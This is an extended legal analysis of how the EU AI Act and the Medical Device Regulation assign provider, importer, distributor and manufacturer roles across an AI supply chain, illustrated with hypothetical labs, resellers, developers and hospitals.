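Importers and distributors of AI systems have duties only if the system is high-risk. For example, a dealer in Munich that brings a US company's ordinary chatbot to the EU market under the US company's name is an importer but has no importer duties. The distributor rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24* reproduces in full, requires much the same checks as general product law. If a distributor has reason to think that a system it has already supplied is non-compliant, it must correct, withdraw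 or recall the system, or make sure that someone else in the supply chain does. The importer rule is in the same part of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. Both rules apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Hosts, mirrors and compressed copies

When a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider. Platform B therefore doesn't have to check whether Lab A has a copyright policy, or whether Company C's fine-tuning crossed the one-third threshold. A file of weights is not a system, but B could become a distributor if someone used the platform to supply a complete high-risk system, such as a ready-to-run triage assistant. B may also be affected by the Product Liability Directive, which has rules on online platforms,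 and the Cyber Resilience Act, which has a separate role, the open-source steward, for some organisations that support open-source software.

A mirror is a copy of the same files on another site. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, so whether a mirror's operator does this depends on what counts as the first time. Under general product law, the test applies to each individual item, and every download creates a new one. For models, the European Commission instead counts the first commercial supply of the model in the EU. In its example, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already available in the EU is not a provider and needn't verify that the model complies. By the same reasoning, someone who mirrors A's model after A has released it in the EU is not a provider either.

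The result is less satisfactory if the first release wasn't commercial. Suppose a university publishes a model purely for research and a company later mirrors it to attract customers. The company makes the first commercial supply, but it neither developed the model nor had it developed, so the model has no provider under the definition's wording.

Compressing A's model by quantisation changes nearly every stored number, so it could count as a modification, but it involves almost no training. Some methods run sample texts through the model to decide how to round its parameters. With 128 samples of 2,048 tokens, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on A's model, less than one 50-millionth of the one-third threshold. Whoever does it could be a provider only under the general test of significant change. Very aggressive compression can ruin a model's abilities, which is literally a significant change,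 but the Commission seems very unlikely to pursue anyone for that unless the safeguards were also weakened.

### Cloud firms and API resellers

A cloud firm can run A's model on its own servers and sell access without giving anyone the weights. The European Commission lists both APIs and cloud services as ways to place a model on the market, so selling this access counts as supplying the model. But if A has already placed the model on the EU market, the cloud firm is only making it available again, and A remains the provider.

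The Act's definition of placing on the market concerns the first supply of the model, which fits badly with treating each new channel as a new placing. The Commission's wording leaves some room for that reading, because its list includes a model "made available for the first time on the Union market via" an API. Even on that reading, the cloud firm wouldn't have developed the model.

Reseller E is in the same position as the cloud firm, apart from its brand. The answer would change if E had paid C to train a clinical model to E's specification and the work was large enough to produce a new model, because the definition covers having a model developed. The European Commission decides case by case under whose authority a model was trained, and it looks at contracts among other things. The agreement between C and E could therefore matter more than whose engineers ran the training.

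E may also be supplying an AI system. If it adds standing instructions, a content filter and a chat page, it offers more than access to a model and is the provider of the resulting system. Hacker and Holweg write that if the system isn't high-risk, E has only baseline duties, such as transparency and AI literacy among staff. In practice, transparency mostly means telling people that they are dealing with an AI and making generated content detectable. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that also postponed the high-risk rules, softened the literacy duty to require only that companies take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to make the systems' output detectable.

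The missing roles cause the most trouble for Firm F, which builds on E's API. A model's provider must normally give documentation to companies that build systems on the model. But E is probably not a provider, C is far below the one-third threshold, and A may be exempt because its model is open. F can complain to the European Commission through the channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but only about a model provider's breach of the model rules, so it cannot use the channel to complain about E or B.

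F has a right to a contract if its triage assistant counts as high-risk. Under Article 25(4), as amended, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model or service must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The article exempts suppliers of free open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. E would therefore owe F information that E itself may have no right to demand from C or A.

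### The representative that non-EU providers must appoint

If Lab A exported machines from the US, an importer in the EU would also answer to the authorities. Models have no importer. Article 54 partly makes up for this by requiring a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market.

According to the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model is placed on the market, gives the AI Office information on request, and cooperates in any action concerning the model, even when the model is part of someone else's system. The AI Office may deal with the representative instead of the provider.

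The representative has more responsibility here than under general product law, where the role is mostly administrative. If it has reason to think that A is breaching the Act, for example because A never adopted a copyright policy, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The rule gives A a good reason to comply, but also some reason to choose a representative that asks few questions.

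Platform B does not become A's representative by hosting its model, because B has no mandate from A. If A meets the conditions of the open-source exemption, it doesn't need a representative. The AI Office would then have to write to A in the US, since no company in the EU is responsible for the model.

### The open-source exemption

The exemption removes the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. To qualify, the provider must meet conditions on the licence, payment and publication.

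The licence must give everyone the right to obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on, whether changed or not. The European Commission does not accept a licence as open-source if any of these rights is missing. A licence that bans redistribution, or requires users to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses, does not qualify. The developer may ask for credit and require people to share modified versions on comparable terms. It may also verify users' identities for security reasons, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

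Safety terms are harder to judge. The Commission wants the licence to place no restrictions on use except those on attribution and onward sharing, but it also accepts proportionate, objective terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on designing weapons would probably be acceptable, but a ban on competing with the developer would not be, because it has nothing to do with safety. It is unclear whether a blanket ban on medical use, which would matter to C, would be acceptable.

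The provider must publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use. The information about use must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build the model into a system, so a one-line description is not enough.

The payment condition covers more than a price for the download.

| Arrangement | Does it count as charging? |
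| --- | --- |
| Free for academics, paid for commercial or large-scale use | Yes |
| Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access | Yes |
| The provider hosts the model only on its own site, which charges for entry or shows paid advertisements | Yes |
| Users must hand over personal data for anything beyond the model's security | The Commission treats it the same way |
| Optional paid support, or a premium version alongside the free model | No |
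| Transactions between microenterprises | No |

A can therefore publish its model on Platform B even if B shows advertisements, because B is not A's own site. E's fees shouldn't make A lose the exemption either, since anyone can still download the model for free. A could probably even sell API access itself, as long as buying it remained optional.

An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the policy must identify and respect rights holders' reservations, including through state-of-the-art technology, and the summary must follow a template from the AI Office. These duties remain because people can learn very little about the training data from published weights. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exemption also doesn't cover the paragraph of Article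 53 that requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the open-model exemption. The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and growth, and that publishing them brings transparency. Transparency may make some documentation less necessary, but it doesn't replace testing for dangerous abilities, and nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so there is good reason to keep the safety duties for models with systemic risk. It is less obvious why their providers must also write the full documentation and appoint a representative, when the weights are just as public as those of exempt models. The best reason is probably that the AI Office needs a file to check the safety work against and someone in the EU to ask about it.

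### Models that developers keep out of the EU

A developer that stays out of the EU to avoid these duties could still acquire them if someone else builds its model into a product and sells that product there. The European Commission considers the model placed on the EU market together with the product, and the original developer to be the model's provider.

The developer can prevent this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model there, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. If a company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU anyway, the company becomes the provider of both.

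Licences differ in how well they meet this test. The Chinese company Tencent has released several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that excludes the EU from its territory and forbids use outside that territory, which seems clear enough. Meta's 2024 terms for Llama 3.2 did not license its image-accepting models to individuals living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there, but this restriction didn't apply to end users of products that incorporate the models. A US company could therefore build one into an app and offer the app to Europeans without breaching the restriction. Meta wrote these terms before the Commission published its guidelines, but under the Commission's test Meta would probably still be the provider of the model in that app.

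A licence term that excludes the EU may not help a developer that still lets people in the EU download the model. The rule on exclusions covers models that their developer first supplied outside the EU, and uploading a model for direct download on the EU market counts as placing it on that market. A developer that relies on an exclusion would be wise to block EU downloads too.

A company that brings a model into the EU when the model's licence excludes the EU takes on duties it can hardly fulfil. Suppose A's licence had excluded the EU, and F had downloaded A's model in the US, built its assistant on it there and sold the assistant to Hospital G. F would have to summarise 15 trillion tokens of training text that it has never seen. It couldn't use the open-source exemption, because a licence that forbids use in the EU doesn't give everyone the required rights. It would also be breaching the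 licence. The rule therefore strongly discourages companies from building EU products on such models. That is probably its main value, since A, the only company with the necessary information, has no duty to provide it.

The Commission's rule covers only models inside systems. If someone in the EU uploads an excluded model to a download site, the developer hasn't placed it on the EU market and the uploader hasn't developed it, so neither fits the definition of a provider. An importer role would solve this. Without one, the Commission would have to stretch the definition again, as it did for the company that builds the model into a product.

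### Putting a new name on someone else's model

Reseller E sells C's model under E's own brand. For high-risk systems, Article 25(1)(a) makes a company the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a system already on the market. Hacker and Holweg argue that the same rule should apply to general-purpose models by analogy. In their example, an imaginary Prompt Company gives its employees a tool based on GPT-4 or an open-source model and calls it "PromptCompany-GPT". They would treat the company as the provider of the model because people who trust its name have a reason to trust the tool. They also think the rule is easy to avoid, since the company could call the tool "UnicornGPT" instead.

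General product law offers them some support, because it treats a supermarket as the manufacturer of its own-brand kettles. The Commission's approach to excluded models also supports them, because it makes a company the provider of a model that it didn't develop. But in that case the model would otherwise have no provider, whereas when E rebrands C's version, A is still the provider of the original model.

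The wording of the Act supports the opposite reading. To count as the provider of a system or a model, a company must develop it or have it developed. A company that merely rebrands a finished system doesn't obviously meet that definition, which is presumably why the legislators added Article 25(1)(a). That rule covers only high-risk systems, even though the Act has a whole chapter on general-purpose models. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council had an opportunity to extend the rule when they amended other paragraphs of Article 25, but they left paragraph 1 unchanged. This is weak evidence, since their aim was to simplify the Act.

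More seriously, the analogy would make the one-third line almost irrelevant. Most modifiers rename the model, as C did with its clinical version, and if the new name alone made them providers, the amount of compute they used would no longer matter. A company that changed only the name would have all of a provider's duties, even though one that retrained A's model with 30% of the original compute and kept A's name would normally have none. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a modifier becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly.

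It is also unclear what E would have to do as a provider. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to its modification, and E has made none. Either E has no duties, or it has to document training that other companies carried out. Someone who rebrands a high-risk system can at least turn to the initial provider, which under the amended Article 25(2) must hand over documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The Act gives no such right to a company that rebrands a model.

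Giving the model an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" may not keep a company from counting as its provider, because Article 25(1)(a) covers trademarks and the company can register the name as one. An invented name also hides the model's origin just as well as the company's own name does. PromptCompany-GPT may never be on the market, because internal use doesn't always count as placing a model there.

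E is therefore probably not the provider of C's model, although only the Court of Justice can settle the point. E can easily reduce the remaining risk by naming C's model in its documentation and not suggesting that E helped develop it. E would then have a good argument that Hacker and Holweg's rule doesn't cover it, because the rule applies to branding that suggests a stake in the development. F would also learn whose training data to ask about.

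## When a downstream company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system

The AI Act has clearer rules for people who change or rebrand AI systems than for those who change models. Under Article 25(1), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives in its current wording, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
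- substantially modifies such a system, and the result is still high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, exam grading and emergency patient triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under EU safety law. Neither criterion depends on compute, so a company that changes a system can't rely on the one-third threshold for modified models.

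The new provider takes on all the duties of a provider. Schnurr lists requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider must also carry out the conformity assessment. A hospital or retailer that thinks of itself as a customer is unlikely to have the documentation needed for this.

### Putting a name on a high-risk system

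If Hospital G replaces Firm F's name with its own on the triage assistant, G becomes the provider even though it hasn't changed the software. Article 25(1)(a) doesn't require G to supply the assistant to anyone else, so on a literal reading a hospital logo on the login screen could be enough. It seems more sensible to ask whether G presents the assistant as its own product, which it doesn't do if its logo appears next to the words "supplied by F".

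This is the only trigger that applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, so G and F can agree that F keeps them. Under general product law, a supermarket can't hand responsibility for its own-brand kettles back to the factory by contract. It is unclear whether an authority must accept such an agreement, or whether the agreement only lets G claim its costs from F.

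### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after it is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

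Unlike the Blue Guide's general test, this definition does not require a new kind of hazard or a higher risk. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, so even an update that makes a system more accurate could "affect" its compliance. It is better to ask whether the old assessment still proves that the changed system complies. If the provider tested one version for bias and the new version gives noticeably different answers, the old test results are weak evidence that the new version complies, even if it is better on average.

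Article 43(4), quoted in full in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

F could use this exception if its triage assistant learned from nurses' corrections. F would have to specify in advance what the assistant learns from, how much its scores may change and how F checks them. A statement that the assistant "may improve over time" would be too vague. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

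Planned retraining can fall outside the definition of a substantial modification even if it happens once a year rather than continuously, because the definition excludes planned changes. Providers therefore have to choose at the start how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more in testing and documentation, but customers can then adapt the system without becoming providers. A narrow one costs the vendor less and leaves more of the later work to whoever changes the system.

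### A hiring system and its variants

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used for training or validation. It also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who fits the position.

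Unless the vendor's assessment covered all this, the retailer has very probably become the provider. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and the new data and the video feature can change the system's accuracy and risks. Schnurr then considers each element separately, and it becomes much less certain that the retailer is the provider.

| Change | For treating it as substantial | Against |
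| --- | --- | --- |
| The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | Recruitment is still the same listed use, and the software is unchanged |
| The retailer periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and the vendor may have planned for retraining |
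| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Different people get interviews | The vendor built these settings and could have assessed their full range |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | The system's accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for upgrades |

Extending the system to every job looks more substantial than Schnurr suggests. He considers the case ambiguous because the purpose grows within a single listed use. But the definition refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, and a system that the vendor checked on applicants for shop work may rank accountants badly. Changing the settings looks less substantial. A vendor that offers a slider should know what happens at both ends, so a customer who stays within the permitted range has done nothing unforeseen.

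A vendor that replaces the model remains the provider. The only dispute is whether it needs a new conformity assessment.

A replacement further up the chain is harder to classify. Reseller E could put a different model behind the same API, which would change F's triage assistant without F doing anything. Article 25(1)(b) applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so read literally, it could make E the provider of F's assistant. That would be strange, since E may not know that the assistant exists. The better view is that E has changed a component and F is still responsible for its own product. F would be wise to insist on a fixed model version.

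A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital feeds one system's surgical risk scores into a second system, which monitors patients on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan it declared in advance, and the ward system then receives inputs outside the range its own vendor validated. Perhaps neither vendor has made a substantial modification, but the ward system may now miss patients who are getting worse.

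A series of minor changes can also amount to a substantial one. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check for this, though he wants the office to weigh the extra work. Without such a check, a provider could replace most of a system in small steps and never assess the result.

### A new purpose without a technical change

The clearest case under Article 25(1)(c) is Schnurr's example of a company that ranks job applicants through an API without changing the model. The vendor did not offer the system as high-risk, but the company uses it for a purpose listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

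The company might be a provider even without this rule, because it has developed a new system, the recruiting tool, and either sells it or puts it into service under its own name. F is in a similar position with its triage assistant. How a company becomes a provider matters because the first provider has a duty to help under Article 25(2) only if one of the three triggers applies. A company that is a provider only because it built its own system must rely on the suppliers' duty in Article 25(4).

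The real dispute is over ordinary office use. In one of Schnurr's variants, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. HR staff screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. In another, university teachers use the assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions.

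On a strict reading, a recruiter who puts a few CVs through a chatbot and asks who is best has changed the chatbot's intended purpose, which makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(1)(c) covers deployers, sets no minimum number of uses and requires no technical change. A decent argument for this reading is that a chatbot's bad advice harms a rejected applicant as much as a bad score from a specialised recruiting tool, and the chatbot may never have been tested for bias in hiring.

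Schnurr objects that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers and run counter to the Act's risk-based approach, since general-purpose systems are designed for many uses. The employer would have to write technical documentation for a chatbot it cannot inspect. The objection is strong, although supporters of the series in which his paper appeared included Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in where the threshold lies.

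The Act's definition of intended purpose also counts against the strict reading. The intended purpose is the use that the *provider* intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A recruiter who pastes in a CV changes none of these. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for some uses outside the intended purpose, and that term would have little point if every such use changed the purpose.

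The rule mentions deployers, so it must apply to some of them. One workable test is whether the organisation has decided to use the system for a listed purpose. An HR director who tells staff to run every application through the chatbot and interview the top ten has made that decision for the organisation, even if nobody wrote any code. The organisation has not made it if a single recruiter uses the chatbot this way against company policy.

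Under this test, the HR assistant is a borderline case. The university is less likely to meet the test, because writing an exam question differs from grading a student. The Act also lets a provider classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk of harm. Summarising a CV could qualify. Comparing candidates is harder to defend as preparation, and the exception does not cover systems that profile people.

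### When the vendor doesn't rule out high-risk uses

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would move much of this responsibility back to the vendor. If a vendor presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the start, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

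Forbidding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough to exclude it. If the terms forbid recruitment but the vendor's website shows a manager using the system to compare CVs, the exclusion fails. The European Commission expects the vendor to describe any limits on use clearly and consistently across all its materials.

Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If the vendor's chatbot is already high-risk because the vendor did not exclude recruitment, an employer that uses it to assess CVs does not make it high-risk and normally remains a deployer. If the vendor has properly excluded recruitment, the same employer may become the provider. The vendor's wording would therefore determine who has to do the conformity assessment.

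This reasoning may not hold if a vendor wrongly treats its chatbot as not high-risk. Providers classify their own systems, subject to supervision by the authorities, so an authority might argue that nobody has "classified" the chatbot as high-risk and that the employer therefore counts as the provider. That would unfairly make the employer responsible for the vendor's mistake, but the wording doesn't clearly prevent it.

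The draft guidelines are strict on vendors, but the final version may be less strict and will not bind the courts. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the guidelines were originally due by 2 February 2026 and that the consultation ran until 23 June.

### Agents that drift into a high-risk use

Article 25(1)(c) is a poor fit for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with other software. Schnurr describes a vendor that adds planning and tool use to a general-purpose system. Once a company connects this agent to its internal systems, the agent's actions may contribute to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that. For example, if a sales manager asks an office agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, it might find the applications folder, rank the candidates and invite three of them to an interview.

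The agent has done what a recruiting tool does, but it is hard to say who changed its purpose. The vendor gave it the ability to act, the employer gave it access to the applications, and the manager gave it a vague instruction. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That helps decide whether the system is high-risk, but not who its provider is.

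If the vendor marketed the agent for general office work without excluding recruitment, the draft suggests that the vendor is the provider. The case is harder if the vendor did exclude recruitment and the employer never decided to use the agent for it. Under a test that requires a decision by the organisation, there would be no new provider. One could argue that giving an agent access to job applications and letting it act on them unsupervised is enough of a decision. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on this point, and it is most needed in this case.

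### What the first provider still owes

When one of the triggers applies, the company that first supplied the system is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system" under Article 25(2). The hiring vendor would therefore have no provider duties for the version the retailer rebuilt, but would keep them for the copies its other customers use.

The first provider must still give the new one documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added these details to a previously general duty to cooperate. The documentation must be sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations.

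Just before the final text came out, Schnurr asked for guidance on what documentation and access a new provider can expect. The new wording answers part of that, but it doesn't settle how much the first provider may withhold, because Article 25(5) still protects its trade secrets and other confidential information. The Act also doesn't appear to require the new provider to tell the first one about the modification, so the first provider may not learn that it owes help until it receives a request.

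A vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. This works for a general-purpose chatbot, but it makes no sense for the hiring vendor, whose system was already high-risk when the retailer bought it.

Taken literally, the exclusion disapplies all of Article 25(2), including the part that releases the first provider. A chatbot vendor that ruled out high-risk use would then remain a provider alongside the company that ignored its terms. The legislators probably didn't intend this, since the same sentence then mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation. In any case, the vendor of a system that isn't high-risk has few provider duties to be released from.

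It is also uncertain how clear the exclusion must be. Schnurr asks where the vendor should put it and whether the vendor must support it with technical safeguards. The Commission's draft on classification suggests a demanding standard, since a clause too weak to keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category presumably should not excuse its vendor from helping the downstream company.

### Suppliers of models and components

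Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between E and F, and it requires the same of anyone else who supplies a part of a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

The exception for free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. If F had used an open-source program to format its patient records, the program's developers would owe F nothing. But if F had downloaded Lab A's model directly, A could not rely on the exception, even though the model has an open licence and anyone can download it.

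It is hard to imagine how that would work, because A doesn't know who has downloaded its model, and thousands of companies could ask it for a written agreement. A could argue that publishing a file for everyone does not count as supplying it to F, and that the duty applies only where there is a business relationship. But the legislators specifically excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exception, and that exclusion would have little effect if publishing a model never counted as supplying it.

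Article 25(4) has no exclusion like the one in Article 25(2). Schnurr finds it unclear whether a vendor that has forbidden high-risk modification could still owe help as a supplier when someone builds its system into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendment rewrote both paragraphs but still put the exclusion only in Article 25(2), which suggests that the supplier's duty still applies to such a vendor. But a vendor whose terms forbid high-risk use has not agreed to supply anything for that purpose, and it seems harsh to make it help a customer who is breaking the contract. A company planning a high-risk product should settle this question before it builds on such a system.

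### Manufacturers that put AI into their products

Article 25(3) has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. The product manufacturer is the provider if the system goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name after the product is on the market. A lift company that buys door-control software and sells it as part of its own lift therefore has the provider's duties, and the software firm has a supplier's duties under Article 25(4).

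The 2026 amendment narrowed this rule. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The rule also no longer covers machinery, because the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to the part of the Act's annex that lists products exempt from most of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

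By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can remove duplicate duties under the AI Act. Article 25 is among the articles it may limit, so the division of roles described here could still change before it takes effect for AI in medical devices, toys and lifts.

### Missing guidelines and later dates

*Article 96* of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but there is no fixed deadline for either. Both are on the Commission's list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the AI Office would develop several sets in 2026, including one on the value chain. By early December 2026, neither the Article 25 guidelines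 nor those on substantial modification appeared to have been published, nor did a final version of the guidelines on high-risk classification.

The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so nobody becomes a provider under that article before 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, or before 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was published that month and that the rest were still in development.

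Systems on the market before the cut-off date get a grace period. A vendor that has lawfully supplied at least one unit by then can keep supplying the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design.

Older systems are difficult to judge because Article 3(23) compares a change with what the provider foresaw in the initial conformity assessment, and a system under the grace period may never have had one. If a retailer retrains such a system in 2028, the vendor could say that no assessment covered the change, so it was unforeseen and the retailer is now the provider. The retailer could answer that without an assessment there is nothing to compare the change with. A buyer can avoid this dispute by asking the vendor, before the dates arrive, which changes it has planned for and tested.

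## Who is the manufacturer when a model becomes a medical device

The AI Act's high-risk rules won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, but medical device law already covers Firm F's triage assistant. Under this law, who counts as the manufacturer depends mainly on who gives the software a medical purpose, and much less on who trained the model or how much compute they used.

### A medical purpose makes the device

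The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. As under the AI Act, the manufacturer's instructions and promotional material define the intended purpose. So do the label and the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's analysis of the evidence that the device is safe and works. A general-purpose model is not a medical device merely because it can discuss chest pain.

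The Regulation keeps the general definition of a manufacturer and extends it to anyone who fully refurbishes a device, or has this done, and markets it under their own name. F designed the assistant, gave it a medical purpose and sells it under its own name, so F is the manufacturer of the whole device, including the model, even though it never trained a model and reaches this one only through an API.

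| Party | Role under EU device law | What would change this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A | None | Promoting its model for diagnosis or triage |
| Company C | Probably none, if it offers its model to developers as raw material | Presenting the model as ready to support decisions about patients |
| Reseller E | None, as a supplier of a component | Selling its API as a triage service, or selling F's assistant under E's brand |
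| Firm F | Manufacturer | Building the assistant for another company that markets it as its own |
| Hospital G | User | Changing the assistant or its purpose, or building its own |

C is the hardest to classify. Training a model on clinical text improves its handling of medical language but doesn't give it a medical purpose. C probably falls outside the Regulation if its download page describes "a language model for clinical research", but probably falls within it if the page says the model can "predict sepsis from nursing notes". A disclaimer such as "not for clinical use" wouldn't outweigh a demonstration video in which the model ranks emergency patients, because the video is promotional material too.

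F can't avoid the Regulation by keeping the software on its own servers. Article 6 covers devices that companies offer online to people or organisations in the EU. It also covers devices that never go on the market but that a company uses commercially to provide them with remote diagnostic or therapeutic services. A US company that runs its own model and sends only the diagnosis to a patient in Spain must therefore use a compliant device.

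Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. For class IIa and above, the conformity assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, so F can't simply declare that its assistant complies.

### When someone else takes on the manufacturer's duties

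Under Article 16(1), a distributor, an importer or anyone else takes on the manufacturer's obligations if they:

- make a device available on the market under their own name or trademark;
- change the intended purpose of a device that is already on the market or in service; or
- modify such a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

As an exception to the first case, a distributor or importer may sell a device under its own brand without becoming the manufacturer if it agrees with the manufacturer that the manufacturer stays responsible, and the label identifies the manufacturer. E could sell F's assistant on those terms. Hospital G doesn't need the exception, because putting its logo on a login screen for its own nurses doesn't make the device available on the market. On a literal reading of the AI Act, however, the same logo could make G a provider.

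A device's purpose can change without any technical work. If F specifies its assistant for adults and a distributor advertises it for children, the distributor takes on F's duties. A nurse who uses it once on a child does not change its purpose. A written hospital policy of using it on children comes closer to doing so, but the Regulation doesn't settle whether a user's internal policy can change a purpose that the manufacturer defines.

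The modification test is stricter than those in most other product laws. Ampovska points out in *From user to manufacturer* that the change need only have the potential to affect compliance. It doesn't have to be unforeseen or raise the risk. If G retrains F's assistant on its own patients, or rewrites the model's standing instructions for ranking symptoms, G will probably meet this test, even if the scores improve. As under the AI Act, adjusting a setting within the range F tested should not count.

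Article 16 exempts people who adapt a device for an individual patient without changing its purpose. It also lists changes that don't count as modifications. A distributor may translate the manufacturer's label and instructions, add information needed to market the device in a particular country, and change the outer packaging or pack size if this is necessary for sale there and can't affect the device.

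A distributor or importer that relabels or repackages a device must state what it did and give its name and address. It needs a quality management system and a notified body's certificate for that system. It must inform the manufacturer and the national authority at least 28 days before supplying the device.

The permission for translation lets a distributor translate F's manual into Polish, but it does not extend to making the assistant read Polish nursing notes. Doing so changes the input to a model that F may have tested only in English, and the accuracy figures in F's file no longer apply to the product.

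Anyone who falls under Article 16(1) needs a risk management system, a clinical evaluation and technical documentation, but the article gives them no right to the original manufacturer's file. G would have to get the documents from F by agreement or produce its own evidence.

### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

Suppose G downloads C's model and builds its own triage tool. Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution in the EU makes and uses only in-house from most of the Regulation. The tool must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and G must:

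- keep the tool within its own legal entity;
- make and use it under an appropriate quality management system;
- justify in its documentation why an equivalent device on the market can't meet its patients' specific needs, or can't do so well enough;
- document the design, manufacturing process and performance, and follow that documentation;
- publish a declaration that identifies the hospital and the device and explains any requirements the device doesn't fully meet; and
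- review clinical experience, correct problems and give the authority information on request.

The justification is the hardest condition to meet while F sells a similar product. G might succeed if its patients mostly speak a language that F's assistant handles badly. A lower price would be a poor argument, because saving money is not a need of the patient group. G also can't pass the tool to a neighbouring hospital that is a separate legal entity, and presumably can't upload it for others to download. The exemption excludes manufacture on an industrial scale, and member states may restrict particular types of in-house device.

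It is less clear whether G could use the exemption to retrain the assistant it bought from F. The article covers devices that the hospital "manufactured", but it also requires the hospital to justify their "manufacturing, modification and use", which suggests that modified devices can qualify. If so, G would face lighter requirements than a full manufacturer, provided it could describe the design of a product that someone else built.

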